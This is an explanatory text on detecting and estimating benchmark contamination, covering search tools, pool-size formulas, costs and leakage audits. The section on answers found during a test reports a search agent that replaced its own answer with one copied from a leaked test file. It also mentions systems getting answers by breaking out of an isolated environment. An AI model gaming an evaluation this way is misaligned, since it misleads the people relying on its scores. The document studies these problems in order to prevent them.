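*BenchMarker* measured how well an automated web search finds published questions. The tool sends a question and its correct answer to a search service, and a language model judges whether any returned page contains the item exactly or almost exactly. Pages that contain only the relevant fact do not count, because reading them would not let a model memorise the item itself.

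To test the tool, people searched by hand for 229 multiple-choice questions on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave, and found 54% of them. The table compares six search services, each with GPT-5 as the judge. The detection rates are approximations derived from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| Search service | Agreement with people | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 56% |
| Serper | 68% | 55% |
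| Perplexity | 64% | 38% |
| Exa | 59% | 29% |
| Tavily | 58% | 27% |
| Brave | 54% | 17% |

When the Google version flagged a question, it was right 86% of the time. But it missed nearly half of the questions that people had found online, and about 37% of the questions it passed were online. The developers say this is because Google's search API returns only some of the results that the public site shows.

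These rates may not hold for an ordinary candidate pool, because the developers deliberately included many questions that their tool had flagged. The comparison also treats the people's searches as correct, so the true detection rates could be lower if some of the questions they failed to find were online.

Using several search services would probably catch more items, but an item with no matches may still be on the web. No search engine covers the whole web, and some pages require a login or a subscription. Rankings also change, so the same query may return different pages a month later. A builder can record the date, the queries and a copy of each matching page so that others can check the matches.

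### Separating the same problem from a similar one

A research agent needs instructions on what counts as a match, because almost any mathematics problem resembles something online. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed ones for *QEDBENCH*, a study of how well models grade proofs. They collected 272 university-level proof problems, mostly from textbooks and qualifying exams, and reworded each one by hand. They then asked the agent o3-deep-research to look for complete solutions in papers, lecture notes, forums, solution manuals and other sources.

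The agent could report two kinds of match. An exact solution answers the identical problem. An equivalent solution answers a rephrased version with the same mathematical objects, parameters and constraints, perhaps with different symbols. For an equivalent solution, the agent had to state how the symbols correspond, for example that the source's *n* is the problem's *k*. It also had to give a link and a short piece of evidence. Analogous problems, generalizations and special cases did not count.

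Under these rules, a page with a full solution to the Quora question would probably count as equivalent to the first AIME problem, while the page about *n*² + 27 would not count as equivalent to the other. The strictness of the rules matters to a benchmark builder because the agent would report no match for a page that proves a general theorem, even if that page contains the whole argument needed for a special case.

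The agent found solutions for 88 of the 272 problems and none for 126. The other 58 were too unclear to classify, including all 19 problems in graph theory. Gonzalez and colleagues kept all 272 in the benchmark and used the search results to compare scores. Keeping only the problems with no solution found would have left 126, or 46%.

Human experts graded proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1, where at least 0.9 was a pass.

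| Search result | Problems | Mean score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution found | 88 | 0.826 | 70.4% |
| No solution found | 126 | 0.809 | 69.3% |

The difference in mean scores, 0.017, was not statistically significant. Even o3-deep-research, which could search the web while solving the problems, scored about the same on both groups. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that contamination was not a main cause of the models' performance.

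The second group may also be contaminated, which weakens the comparison. Its problems came from the same kinds of published sources as the first group's, and their solutions may exist in books or files that the agent could not open. If models had seen solutions to problems in both groups, their scores on the two groups could be similar even if memory helped a lot.

The test is also imprecise. If every proof were independent, the reported scores and their spread would be consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.02 to an advantage of about 0.05 for problems with solutions online. The real uncertainty is larger because five proofs of the same problem are not independent. The groups may also differ in difficulty, which could hide an advantage or create the appearance of one.

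### Adding experts' memory

A web search may miss earlier versions of a problem that are in printed contest papers or in languages the builder did not search. An, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore combined three checks when they built *AMO-Bench*, a set of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. They looked for runs of ten words or tokens that the problems shared with existing datasets such as AIME 2024 and 2025, and searched the web for similar content. At least three experts also reviewed each problem without knowing who wrote it, and had to report whether they had seen a very similar one in a past competition.

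Each of the three checks can catch items that the others miss. A ten-word match finds copies from known datasets, a web search can reach forums that those datasets leave out, and an experienced problem-setter may recognise an old idea in new wording. But experts forget things, and three people will have seen only a small part of the problems used in competitions around the world.

An and colleagues do not report how many candidates they started with or how many each check rejected, which makes it hard to judge the review. If the experts rejected many problems that had passed the other two checks, automated searches alone would be a poor filter for this kind of item. If the checks rejected nothing, either the problems were all original or the checks were too weak to detect those that weren't. Without these counts, other builders also can't estimate how many extra problems they would need.

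### Removing questions that a search can answer

For some items, it is useful to check whether a model with a search tool can find the answer, even if the item itself appears nowhere online. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes a test of this kind used by the Humanity's Last Exam team, which was led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. This number probably includes repeated attempts at the same question, because contributors could revise their work. About 13,000 questions succeeded and went to expert reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates. The final public set has 2,500 questions, or 19% of those that reached the reviewers.

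Some questions that a simple web search could answer got through despite the rules. After the first release, the team gave the questions to models from OpenAI and Perplexity, with and without search tools. It flagged any question that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it. People then checked each flagged question and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

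This test can catch a question whose answer is in an obscure article, even if nobody has written the question down. But it can miss a question whose answer the model has memorised, because the model would answer correctly without searching and the question would not be flagged. This was a smaller problem for Humanity's Last Exam, because several models had already answered its questions incorrectly. In an ordinary candidate pool, the most contaminated items could pass.

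The number of searchable questions is unknown. According to Scale AI's leaderboard page for the benchmark (2025), the public set shrank from 2,700 to 2,500 in April 2025, but that revision also removed questions with errors. The team replaced some of the removed questions with good ones from a backup pool, so it must have removed more than 200. Builders should keep some surplus items after release for replacements like these.

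Model scores were similar before and after the revision, but this is weak evidence about contamination because the test flagged questions that models had answered incorrectly without search. For example, a model without search that answers 216 of 2,700 questions correctly scores 8.0%. Removing 200 questions that it got wrong raises its score only to 8.6%. The removals matter more for models that can search during the test.

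It is better to run such a search before publication, because once a benchmark is online, a search tool may return its published questions and answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) describes this problem in models that search the web during a test.

### When the check leaks the items

A web search sends the item, or part of it, to another organisation. *BenchMarker* sends both the question and the correct answer. A search company may store its users' queries, and an AI company may store prompts and use them for training, depending on its terms. A research agent can spread the item further by passing pieces of it to other search services.

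A stored query is less harmful than a public page with a worked solution, especially if the builder leaves the answer out of the query, but an outsider cannot practically confirm what a company does with that query. A leak would also affect the items the builder most wants to protect, because every item must be searched before it enters the benchmark.

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) guarded against this risk when they prepared the ten research-level mathematics problems for *First Proof Second Batch*. The contributors had solved the problems but not published the solutions. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system before the announcement, except under zero data retention, where the provider does not keep prompts or responses.

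Under that arrangement, the contributors gave their candidate problems to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers wanted to know whether a standard method or a nearby published proof could solve each problem. They discarded two problems. A model immediately reduced one to a known result. For the other, a model's search found a paper from which the result followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. The rules in *QEDBENCH* might have allowed both, since neither case involved a published solution to the same problem.

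The privacy rule weakened the check. The organisers did not try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems that later took the test, because it was not available without data retention. None of the models in the preliminary check solved any of the ten problems, but in the test itself, at least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of them.

One of those seven problems was analogous to one its author had already published a proof for, and three systems solved it by adapting that proof. Some of the solutions followed the earlier paper's wording almost line by line without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues had tried to exclude problems that a closely related proof would answer, but the models in the preliminary check had not linked this problem to the earlier proof.

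Builders can reduce the exposure by searching downloaded corpora first, so that they send fewer items to outside services. They can also search for a distinctive phrase from the question and leave out the answer, although in a short item that phrase may be most of the problem. A builder with many spare items can instead search for a random sample and then leave that sample out of the benchmark. The builder could then estimate how many of the other items are online without revealing them, but would not know which ones to remove.

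## How large the pool must be and what it costs

Every check removes items, so a builder who wants 1,000 questions has to decide in advance how many candidates to make. The number depends on five quantities:

- *T*, the target size;
- *p*, the contaminated share of the candidate pool;
- *s*, the detection rate of the overlap check;
- *f*, the false-positive rate of the overlap check;
- *q*, the share of candidates that pass quality review.

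The simplest version assumes that quality review is independent of contamination, so contaminated and clean candidates pass it equally often.

A contaminated candidate passes the overlap check with probability 1 − *s*, and a clean one with probability 1 − *f*. Weighting these by the two groups' shares of the pool gives the survival rate of the check:

*a* = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

Out of *N* candidates, *N* · *q* · *a* pass both the check and the review. Setting that equal to *T* gives the pool size:

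*N* = *T* / (*q* · *a*)

The first term of *a* is the contaminated part of the survivors, so residual contamination is:

*r* = *p*(1 − *s*) / *a*

The last formula does not contain *N*. A builder who makes twice as many candidates and runs the same check gets twice as many survivors, with the same share of them contaminated. A larger pool reduces contamination only by letting the builder use a stricter filter and still have enough items left.

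### Three worked cases

Suppose the builder needs 1,000 items, 30% of the candidates are contaminated and half pass quality review.

| | 13-word runs | 8-word runs | 13-word runs, leaks mostly paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *s* | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| False-positive rate *f* | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.031 |
| Survival rate *a* | 70.8% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| Pool size *N* | 2,824 | 7,953 | 2,110 |
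| Residual contamination *r* | 4.2% | 1.2% | 28.5% |
| Contaminated items in the benchmark | 42 | 12 | 285 |

Shortening the runs from 13 words to 8 requires 5,129 more candidates and removes about 30 contaminated items from the benchmark, or roughly 170 extra candidates per item removed.

When most leaks are paraphrases, almost every candidate passes the check, so the builder needs the smallest pool but gets by far the most contaminated benchmark. The check reduces contamination only from 30% to 28.5%, and making ten times as many candidates would not reduce it further.

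Only the false-positive rates come directly from measurement. They are the flag rates Li and colleagues found for wireless problems newer than the corpus, and they apply to long technical problems, not short questions.

The other inputs are assumptions, some with a rough anchor:

- The 30% is close to the share of MMLU questions that *Infini-gram mini* found nearly word for word in DCLM-baseline. It suits a pool of collected questions better than one of new questions.
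- The detection rate of 0.1 is near the 10.9% of CodeForces duplicate pairs that all the published filters together removed in the tests by Spiesberger and colleagues. That is a rate over pairs, so the rate over items could be higher.
- The detection rates of 0.9 and 0.99 are guesses.
- Half passing quality review is also a guess. Li and colleagues' experts accepted 77.4% of 5,205 candidates, but a language model had already screened those. Pairs of experts agreed on whether to include a problem only 64% of the time, so a different panel might have produced a different rate.

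### When a stricter check makes the benchmark dirtier

The residual contamination formula is easier to interpret when written as odds, the ratio of contaminated to clean items:

*r* / (1 − *r*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)]

The check multiplies the pool's odds by the second bracket. If *s* equals *f*, the check discards contaminated and clean items at the same rate, so the bracket is 1 and the odds don't change. If *f* rises while *s* stays the same, the odds get worse.

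Suppose the 8-word check flags 64.5% of clean items and detects only 90% of contaminated ones. Then 10.8% of the items kept would be contaminated, compared with 4.2% for the 13-word check, even though the builder would have needed a much larger pool. To leave a smaller share of contaminated items than the 13-word check, the 8-word check would have to detect more than 96.3% of them.

A builder shouldn't assume that it does. If most of the missed leaks are paraphrases or translations, the money is better spent on a search by meaning.

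### Adjusting the pool size

The formula gives an average, so a builder who makes exactly 2,824 candidates has about an even chance of falling short. If candidates pass or fail independently, making 5% more, or about 2,970, reduces that chance to roughly one in forty. The margin should be larger if the candidates come in related groups, such as ten questions from one chapter, because a whole group may fail together.

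Builders who set quotas by topic need to apply the formula to each topic separately. In the earlier biology example, which had no contamination, the check flagged 40% of the common questions and 5% of the obscure ones. Getting 500 survivors of each kind takes 834 common and 527 obscure candidates, or 1,361 in all. Without quotas, 1,291 candidates split evenly would yield 1,000 survivors, but more of them would be obscure than common.

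If quality review keeps 80% of contaminated items and half of clean ones, as in the earlier example, residual contamination in the first case rises from 4.2% to 6.6%. The pool could be slightly smaller, at 2,754 candidates, because more of them pass review.

A builder can estimate *N* without knowing *p*, *s* or *f* by putting a small batch through the whole process. If 140 of 400 candidates survive, the yield is 35% and the builder needs about 2,860 candidates for a benchmark of 1,000. Given sampling error, the plausible range is about 2,500 to 3,300. The batch doesn't show how much contamination remains, because the survivors include any contaminated items that the check missed.

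### What each stage costs

| Stage | Reported cost or effort | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and automated quality checks | $514.76 for 1,854 accepted questions | *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* |
| Wording check with the items indexed | 412 seconds for 3.02 billion 13-word runs | Li and colleagues |
| Building an index of a corpus | 49.8 machine-days for 46 terabytes | *Infini-gram mini* |
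| Querying that index | 0.4 to 1.7 seconds per 50-character string | *Infini-gram mini* |
| Embedding a corpus | about two days on eight H100 GPUs for 260 gigabytes | Spiesberger and colleagues |
| Expert review | 118 hours for 290 questions | *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* |
| Expert writing | more than $120,000 for 448 questions | Sun and colleagues |

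*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* describes a pipeline in which one model writes multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters and a second model checks them. The first model lays out the steps of a solution, then writes a question that requires those steps. The second model can therefore follow the steps, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. If a question fails the final check, the first model can repair it up to three times.

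The pipeline spent $48.67 on 199 accepted questions in personal finance, $181.96 on 685 in corporate finance and $284.13 on 970 in machine learning. That averages 28 cents per accepted question, or 25 cents per candidate. Nearly half of the money went to the checking model. These figures cover only the model calls for writing and checking, and exclude human labour and any search of outside text.

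**Wording checks.** Li and colleagues' program, which indexes the items, used about 6 gigabytes of memory to check 4,027 problems on one workstation. In the test timed in the table, it processed about 7.3 million word runs per second. At that speed, one pass through the 12.9 billion runs in their main corpus would take about half an hour, and one through 15 trillion words would take about 24 days. The time depends mainly on the size of the corpus, so checking 7,953 candidates should take little longer than checking 2,824, whereas a builder who ends up with too few items has to run another full pass.

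Indexing the corpus, by contrast, costs a lot at the start and little for each item. The machine that built Infini-gram mini's index had 128 virtual processors and 2 terabytes of memory. The paper gives no price, but at an assumed rental of $15 an hour, the 49.8 days of indexing would cost about $18,000. The developers estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, or about $430,000 at the same rate.

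Storing an internet-sized index with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). Infini-gram mini compresses the text and the index together, so the index takes up 44% as much space as the original text. An ordinary index of this type, a suffix array, takes up about six times as much space as the text. The compression slows searches because the program has to reconstruct parts of the index as it reads.

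Most builders can use the public index instead of paying to build their own, as long as they are willing to disclose their items. Checking a 60-word question against DCLM-baseline takes nearly a minute and a half if the queries run one after another, because the question contains about 50 strings of 50 characters. At that rate, 2,824 candidates take almost three days and 7,953 take eight days. Running queries in parallel would shorten this.

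**Searching by meaning.** Spiesberger and colleagues used eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. At the same speed and price, embedding the 17 terabytes of DCLM-baseline would take the eight GPUs about 128 days and cost around $74,000. A smaller embedding model would be cheaper but might miss more duplicates.

The judge can also be expensive. Spiesberger and colleagues allowed 500 comparisons per item. If each comparison took 1,000 tokens, the judge would use half a million tokens per candidate, about ten times as many as the textbook pipeline used to write and check one. Screening the pairs with a cheaper model first, as they did, lowers the cost.

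**Expert review.** Two specialists spent an average of 24 minutes on each question they reviewed from the textbook pipeline. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $20 per question, about 70 times the cost of generating one. They reviewed a random sample of about 10%, plus some questions that at least one of two strong models had answered incorrectly, because those are more likely to have wrong reference answers. They found wrong reference answers in three of the 202 randomly sampled questions. Reviewing all 1,854 questions would have taken about 740 hours.

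### Cheap checks first, expert review last

The order of the filters affects the cost, because each filter processes only the items that the earlier ones left. If the filters work independently, their order doesn't affect how many items survive or how many of those are contaminated.

Suppose filter A costs *c*ₐ per item and discards a share *d*ₐ, while filter B costs *c*ᵦ and discards *d*ᵦ. Running A first costs *c*ₐ + (1 − *d*ₐ)*c*ᵦ per candidate, and running B first costs *c*ᵦ + (1 − *d*ᵦ)*c*ₐ. Comparing the two shows that A should go first when

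*c*ₐ / *d*ₐ < *c*ᵦ / *d*ᵦ

The builder should run the filters in order of cost per discarded item, lowest first. An expert who charges $20 per review and rejects half of the items costs $40 per rejection. A wording check that discards 29% of candidates, as in the first worked case, would cost only about $3.40 per rejection even at $1 per candidate.

The table shows what this means for expert time if people review every candidate that reaches them.

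| | 13-word runs | 8-word runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of generating the pool, at 25 cents each | about $700 | about $1,970 |
| Expert review before the check | 2,824 items, 1,130 hours | 7,953 items, 3,180 hours |
| Expert review after the check | 2,000 items, 800 hours | 2,000 items, 800 hours |

If expert review comes last, the experts see *N* · *a* = *T* / *q* items, which is 2,000 however strict the overlap check is. Switching to the stricter check then adds about $1,270 in generation costs to a review bill of $40,000. If expert review came first, the same switch would add more than $100,000.

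For a pool of generated items, a sensible order is:

1. Remove malformed questions and near-duplicates within the pool.
2. Match the wording against downloaded corpora.
3. Search for semantic duplicates, using a cheap judge first and a stronger one for the pairs it flags.
4. Search the web for the remaining items.
5. Send the survivors to experts.

Embedding the corpus takes the same amount of compute however many candidates remain, but the earlier filters leave fewer comparisons for the judge to make.

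Experts often reword questions during review, and the new wording might match known text that the old wording did not. The builder should therefore repeat the wording check on any reworded item.

### Why expert-written items need a different approach

The order above saves money on generated items because they cost almost nothing until someone reviews them. It saves less on expert-written items because the builder has already spent most of the money before any check can run.

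Sun and colleagues note that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost over $120,000 for 448 questions, or at least $268 each. The $500,000 prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam comes to $200 for each of its 2,500 public questions. The evidence is weaker for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. A commenter called flying buttress on the forum LessWrong cites job advertisements from the research organisation Epoch AI that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem.

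Expert-written questions are probably less contaminated to begin with, so they need a smaller surplus. Suppose 2% are contaminated and the builder counts only questions that have passed quality review. With the 13-word check and a detection rate of 0.9, the builder needs 1,051 questions to keep 1,000, of which 0.2% are still contaminated. At GPQA's price, the 51 extra questions cost about $14,000. With the 8-word check and a detection rate of 0.99, the builder needs 2,873 questions. The 1,873 extra questions would cost about $500,000 at GPQA's price, but about $520 from the textbook pipeline.

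Whether to review a flagged item also depends on the cost of replacing it. An expert might take five minutes to read the matching text and see whether it reveals the item, which costs about $4 at the assumed rate. Generating another candidate costs less, so a builder with a generated pool can discard flagged items unread and use quotas to keep the mix of items stable. For an item that cost $268, reading the match is clearly worthwhile, because most flagged items in such a pool are likely to be clean (about 63% with the 13-word check in this example).

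Builders can also save money by asking experts for a two-line outline and searching for similar problems before paying for a finished one. This won't catch every match, since the final wording doesn't exist yet, but it can prevent the most expensive mistakes.

Expensive items still need quality review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. A builder who commissions only enough extra items to cover overlap with known text may still run short when reviewers find mistakes.

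## Leakage that remains after filtering and how to estimate it

Some contaminated items will pass even a careful set of checks. A builder who knows the detection rate and the contaminated share of the pool can use the pool-size formulas to predict how many. Other builders have to estimate residual contamination from the finished benchmark. Better searching catches more of the items that leaked before release, but contamination can still increase afterward as other items leak.

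### Exposure that the search missed

A builder will miss an exposed item if the matching text is in a private training collection or went online after the reference corpus's cutoff date.

The leakage a filter catches can depend heavily on which corpus is searched. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for a run of 15 words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Of the 346 problems long enough to test, 183 (52.9%) had a match. Only 28 of those also had a match in DCLM-baseline, the filtered web collection, so a builder who searched only that collection would have caught 15% of the 183. Most of the other matches were in collections of mathematical text.

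MATH-500's problems had been public for years, so a new benchmark should have far fewer matches in either corpus. But the gap between the two corpora shows that a web crawl can be a very poor substitute for a developer's full training data, and outsiders cannot measure that gap for a closed model.

### Leakage that begins at release

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

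OpenAI looked for leaks by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the share of leaked tasks is unknown.

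The examples also don't show when the leak happened. The bug reports and their fixes were on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before anyone turned them into a benchmark, and many AI developers train models on code from that site. A thorough overlap check would have flagged most of the tasks at the start. After the benchmark's release, people also posted copies of it and discussed it publicly.

Leaks did the most damage on faulty tasks. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests require a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. A model exposed to the fix may produce the right name, while an equally skilled model that was not exposed to it will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned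 the software release that introduced the required detail.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same procedure found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI also wants experts to write more benchmarks in private.

A developer can also train on a published test by mistake. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model from a group of German research institutions. The team wanted its training data to include reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, labels GPQA's only file "train" by default. The team's software selected files by label, so it added reworded GPQA test questions in English and German.

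During that phase of training, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The score rose gradually, with no jump when the questions entered the training data. The HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points in the same phase. The team didn't suspect a problem until outsiders found the questions in the published dataset. It confirmed the error in a revised report in July 2026 and withdrew its GPQA scores. The team didn't train a comparison model without the questions, so nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from them.

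The team now checks each dataset against a list of approved training portions, which addresses the cause directly. It also screens its training data for n-grams from its test suite, but this screening may miss reworded questions like these. Benchmark builders can help by labelling their published files "test". Outsiders found this leak only because the data was open, and the same mistake at a closed company could easily go unnoticed. GPQA is now of little use for measuring the best models. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models.

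### Answers found during a test

A model with web access can look up a published answer while taking the test. The definition of contamination used here doesn't cover such lookups, but they inflate the score in the same way.

For *Search-Time Data Contamination*, researchers at Scale AI ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks and recorded the pages the agents retrieved. The agents found a copy of the test with answers on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% in GPQA. One agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copy, and submitted that instead.

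Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which is roughly half a point on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam. The true effect could be larger, because the count covers only one site. Limiting the agents to pages older than the benchmark also lowered their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, although newer pages may have helped for legitimate reasons. The rates may not apply to other agents, since those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in these tests.

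Angulo and colleagues use cases like this to argue that a benchmark's builder cannot certify everything at release. They sort contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it. Keeping a test private stops only direct leaks of the items. If a private medical test draws on published case reports, for example, models may have read those reports. They call contamination "acquired" when the system obtains the answer during the test, whether from leftover files, from the web or by breaking out of its isolated environment. Whether this happens depends on the model, its tools and its network access in that run, so only the people who ran the test can report on it.

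They propose publishing a short disclosure form with each score, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. Current practice is far from this. In their audit, only one of the 21 documents that described a test in which the system could have looked up answers fully explained the precautions against it. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed about when this category applied, so the count is rough.

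Angulo and colleagues treat the other types of contamination as stable, so that a builder can assess them once at release. The Soofi S case suggests that training contamination is not stable, because that team trained on GPQA's questions years after they became public. Training contamination depends on the training run, just as acquired contamination depends on the test run, so a builder can certify only that certain searches found nothing on a certain date.

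### Checking a random sample of the survivors

The most direct way to estimate residual contamination is to check some of the surviving items by hand. Suppose a builder picks 300 at random and finds no contaminated item. If a share *r* of all survivors were contaminated, the chance of that result would be

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰

If a check of 300 randomly chosen items finds no contamination, the builder can be 95% confident that residual contamination is below about 1%, because the probability of finding none is 5% when the true rate *r* is 0.99%. If the check finds three contaminated items, the upper bound is about 2.6%.

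These bounds assume that the checker recognises every contaminated item. Finding none in 300 gives a bound of 2% if the checker recognises only half of them, and 10% if it recognises one in ten.

The checker needs to search differently and in different places, since repeating the search that the items have already passed would be pointless. For instance, the checker could try several search engines, read the closest texts from an embedding search, and consult textbooks in the field. At 24 minutes per item, the average for expert review in the textbook pipeline, checking 300 items would take 120 hours.

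The builder can test the checker by mixing in items with known leaks, including paraphrases. If the checker catches 16 of 20, the recognition rate is about 80% and the 1% bound becomes 1.2%. With only 20 items, though, the true rate could be as low as 60%, which would raise the bound to 1.7%.

No checker can detect an item whose only copy is in private training data. The bound therefore covers only leaks in places the checker can search. The planted items should resemble the leaks the builder is worried about.

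### Comparing a public half with a private half

To measure leakage after release, a builder can split the finished benchmark at random, publish one half and keep the other private. A model trained before the release should score about the same on both halves. If a model trained later scores higher on the public half, publication has probably helped it.

Small benchmarks can detect only large gaps between public and private scores. With 500 items in each half and a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone can produce a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 3,100 items per half. MMLU-CF, with 10,000 questions in each of its public and secret sets, could detect a gap of a little over 1 point. A large surplus helps because extra items that passed the checks can go into the private half.

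Comparing scores on the public and private halves does not reveal leaks that happened before publication. Both halves came from the same pool and passed the same checks, so they should contain about the same share of these leaked items. If 5% of each half was already contaminated, the model gains equally on both and the gap is zero.

The gap between public and private scores can also understate the effect of publication, because training on the public half can inflate the private score too. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark, scores on the other half often rose. Testing a closed model also discloses the private half to the company that runs it, unless the company agrees to zero data retention.

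### Asking models to recite items

Recall tests check the model itself for contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a strict version on four base models, which have not yet been tuned to act as assistants. The researchers give the model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They count another test item as leaked only if the model writes out that item's complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

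ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (a school science test) and 80.1% of GSM8K. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1%, 0% and 0.8%. ERNIE also reproduced a spelling mistake from HumanEval. Such long exact matches would be hard to explain unless the model had trained on the tests.

It is less clear how much the leaks raised scores. The researchers recalculated each model's scores with every recited item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve an item that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the items, and its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. It got about 86% of the unrecited items right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. Either ERNIE can solve most of these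 problems without having memorised them, or the test missed leaks among the unrecited items.

Looser recall tests produce false positives. One common test gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can complete the rest. Anand ran this test on seven open models, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions that the models should not have seen.

| Share of the problem shown | Flagged for an exact completion | Flagged for a close completion |
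|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

Some of the models could have seen the 2025 problems, but all seven are older than the 2026 problems, and exact matching still flagged 6.2% of cases on those when 80% of the text was shown. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*", which a model can guess without having seen the problem.

The same effect appeared on MATH-500. With 60% of the text shown, the close-match test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but on 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Anand recommends showing no more than 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and comparing each model with models from other families on the same items. If unrelated models complete a problem equally well, its ending is probably just predictable. This comparison cut the flag rate from 22.6%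 to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for other model families.

Recall tests also miss contamination. Anand tested two models that DeepSeek had made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models. Earlier researchers had found that the larger Qwen2.5-Math model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, but the DeepSeek versions recalled almost no more than unrelated models did. They may have lost the ability to recite the text while keeping some benefit from the leak, although Anand's results cannot confirm this.

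Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, are especially hard to test for contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most existing detection methods did little better than guessing on some models that the team had deliberately contaminated.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) tests for contamination without relying on recitation. It measures how a model's confidence changes when other examples from the same dataset are added to its prompt, much as Lau and colleagues do with related documents. This gives evidence about the dataset as a whole, so it is less useful to a builder who wants to know which items to replace.

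If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from an item exactly, that is strong evidence that the item leaked. But recall tests miss so many leaks that the share of items reproduced is a poor estimate of residual contamination.

### Rewording as a second line of defence

A builder might reword the surviving items in case some have leaked. Sun and colleagues tested 20 kinds of update, 16 of which kept the meaning, and none of those 16 significantly raised resistance to contamination on all five benchmarks.

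Some methods helped on particular benchmarks. On RepliQA, a reading test about invented people and events, translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 under mild contamination. On GSM8K, translation made no real difference (0.744 against 0.748).

Heavier changes also altered the test. Sun and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result before and after the update. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms had a fidelity of 0.935, while a combination of six changes, including extra context and additional wrong options, had 0.686. In one case this combination changed a question about the voting age to ask about the United States, but the reference answer was still that it depends on the country. The four methods that changed the meaning, which resisted contamination better, had a fidelity of 0.66 to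 0.77.

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on original and reworded items. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) wrote two new versions of each question and subtracted the model's average score on them from its score on the original. A new version may simply be harder, so they also wrote new, unpublished problems and reworded them the same way. If a model scores 8 points higher on the public originals than on their rewordings, and 2 points higher on the unpublished originals than on theirs, about 6 points could come from having seen the public wording.

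An audit of five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge found no clear advantage for the original wording over rewordings. With that many questions, the audit's simple comparison would detect a 10-point advantage at least 95% of the time. Its stricter rule, which also allows for uncertainty about the difficulty of the rewordings, would detect it only 5% to 11% of the time.

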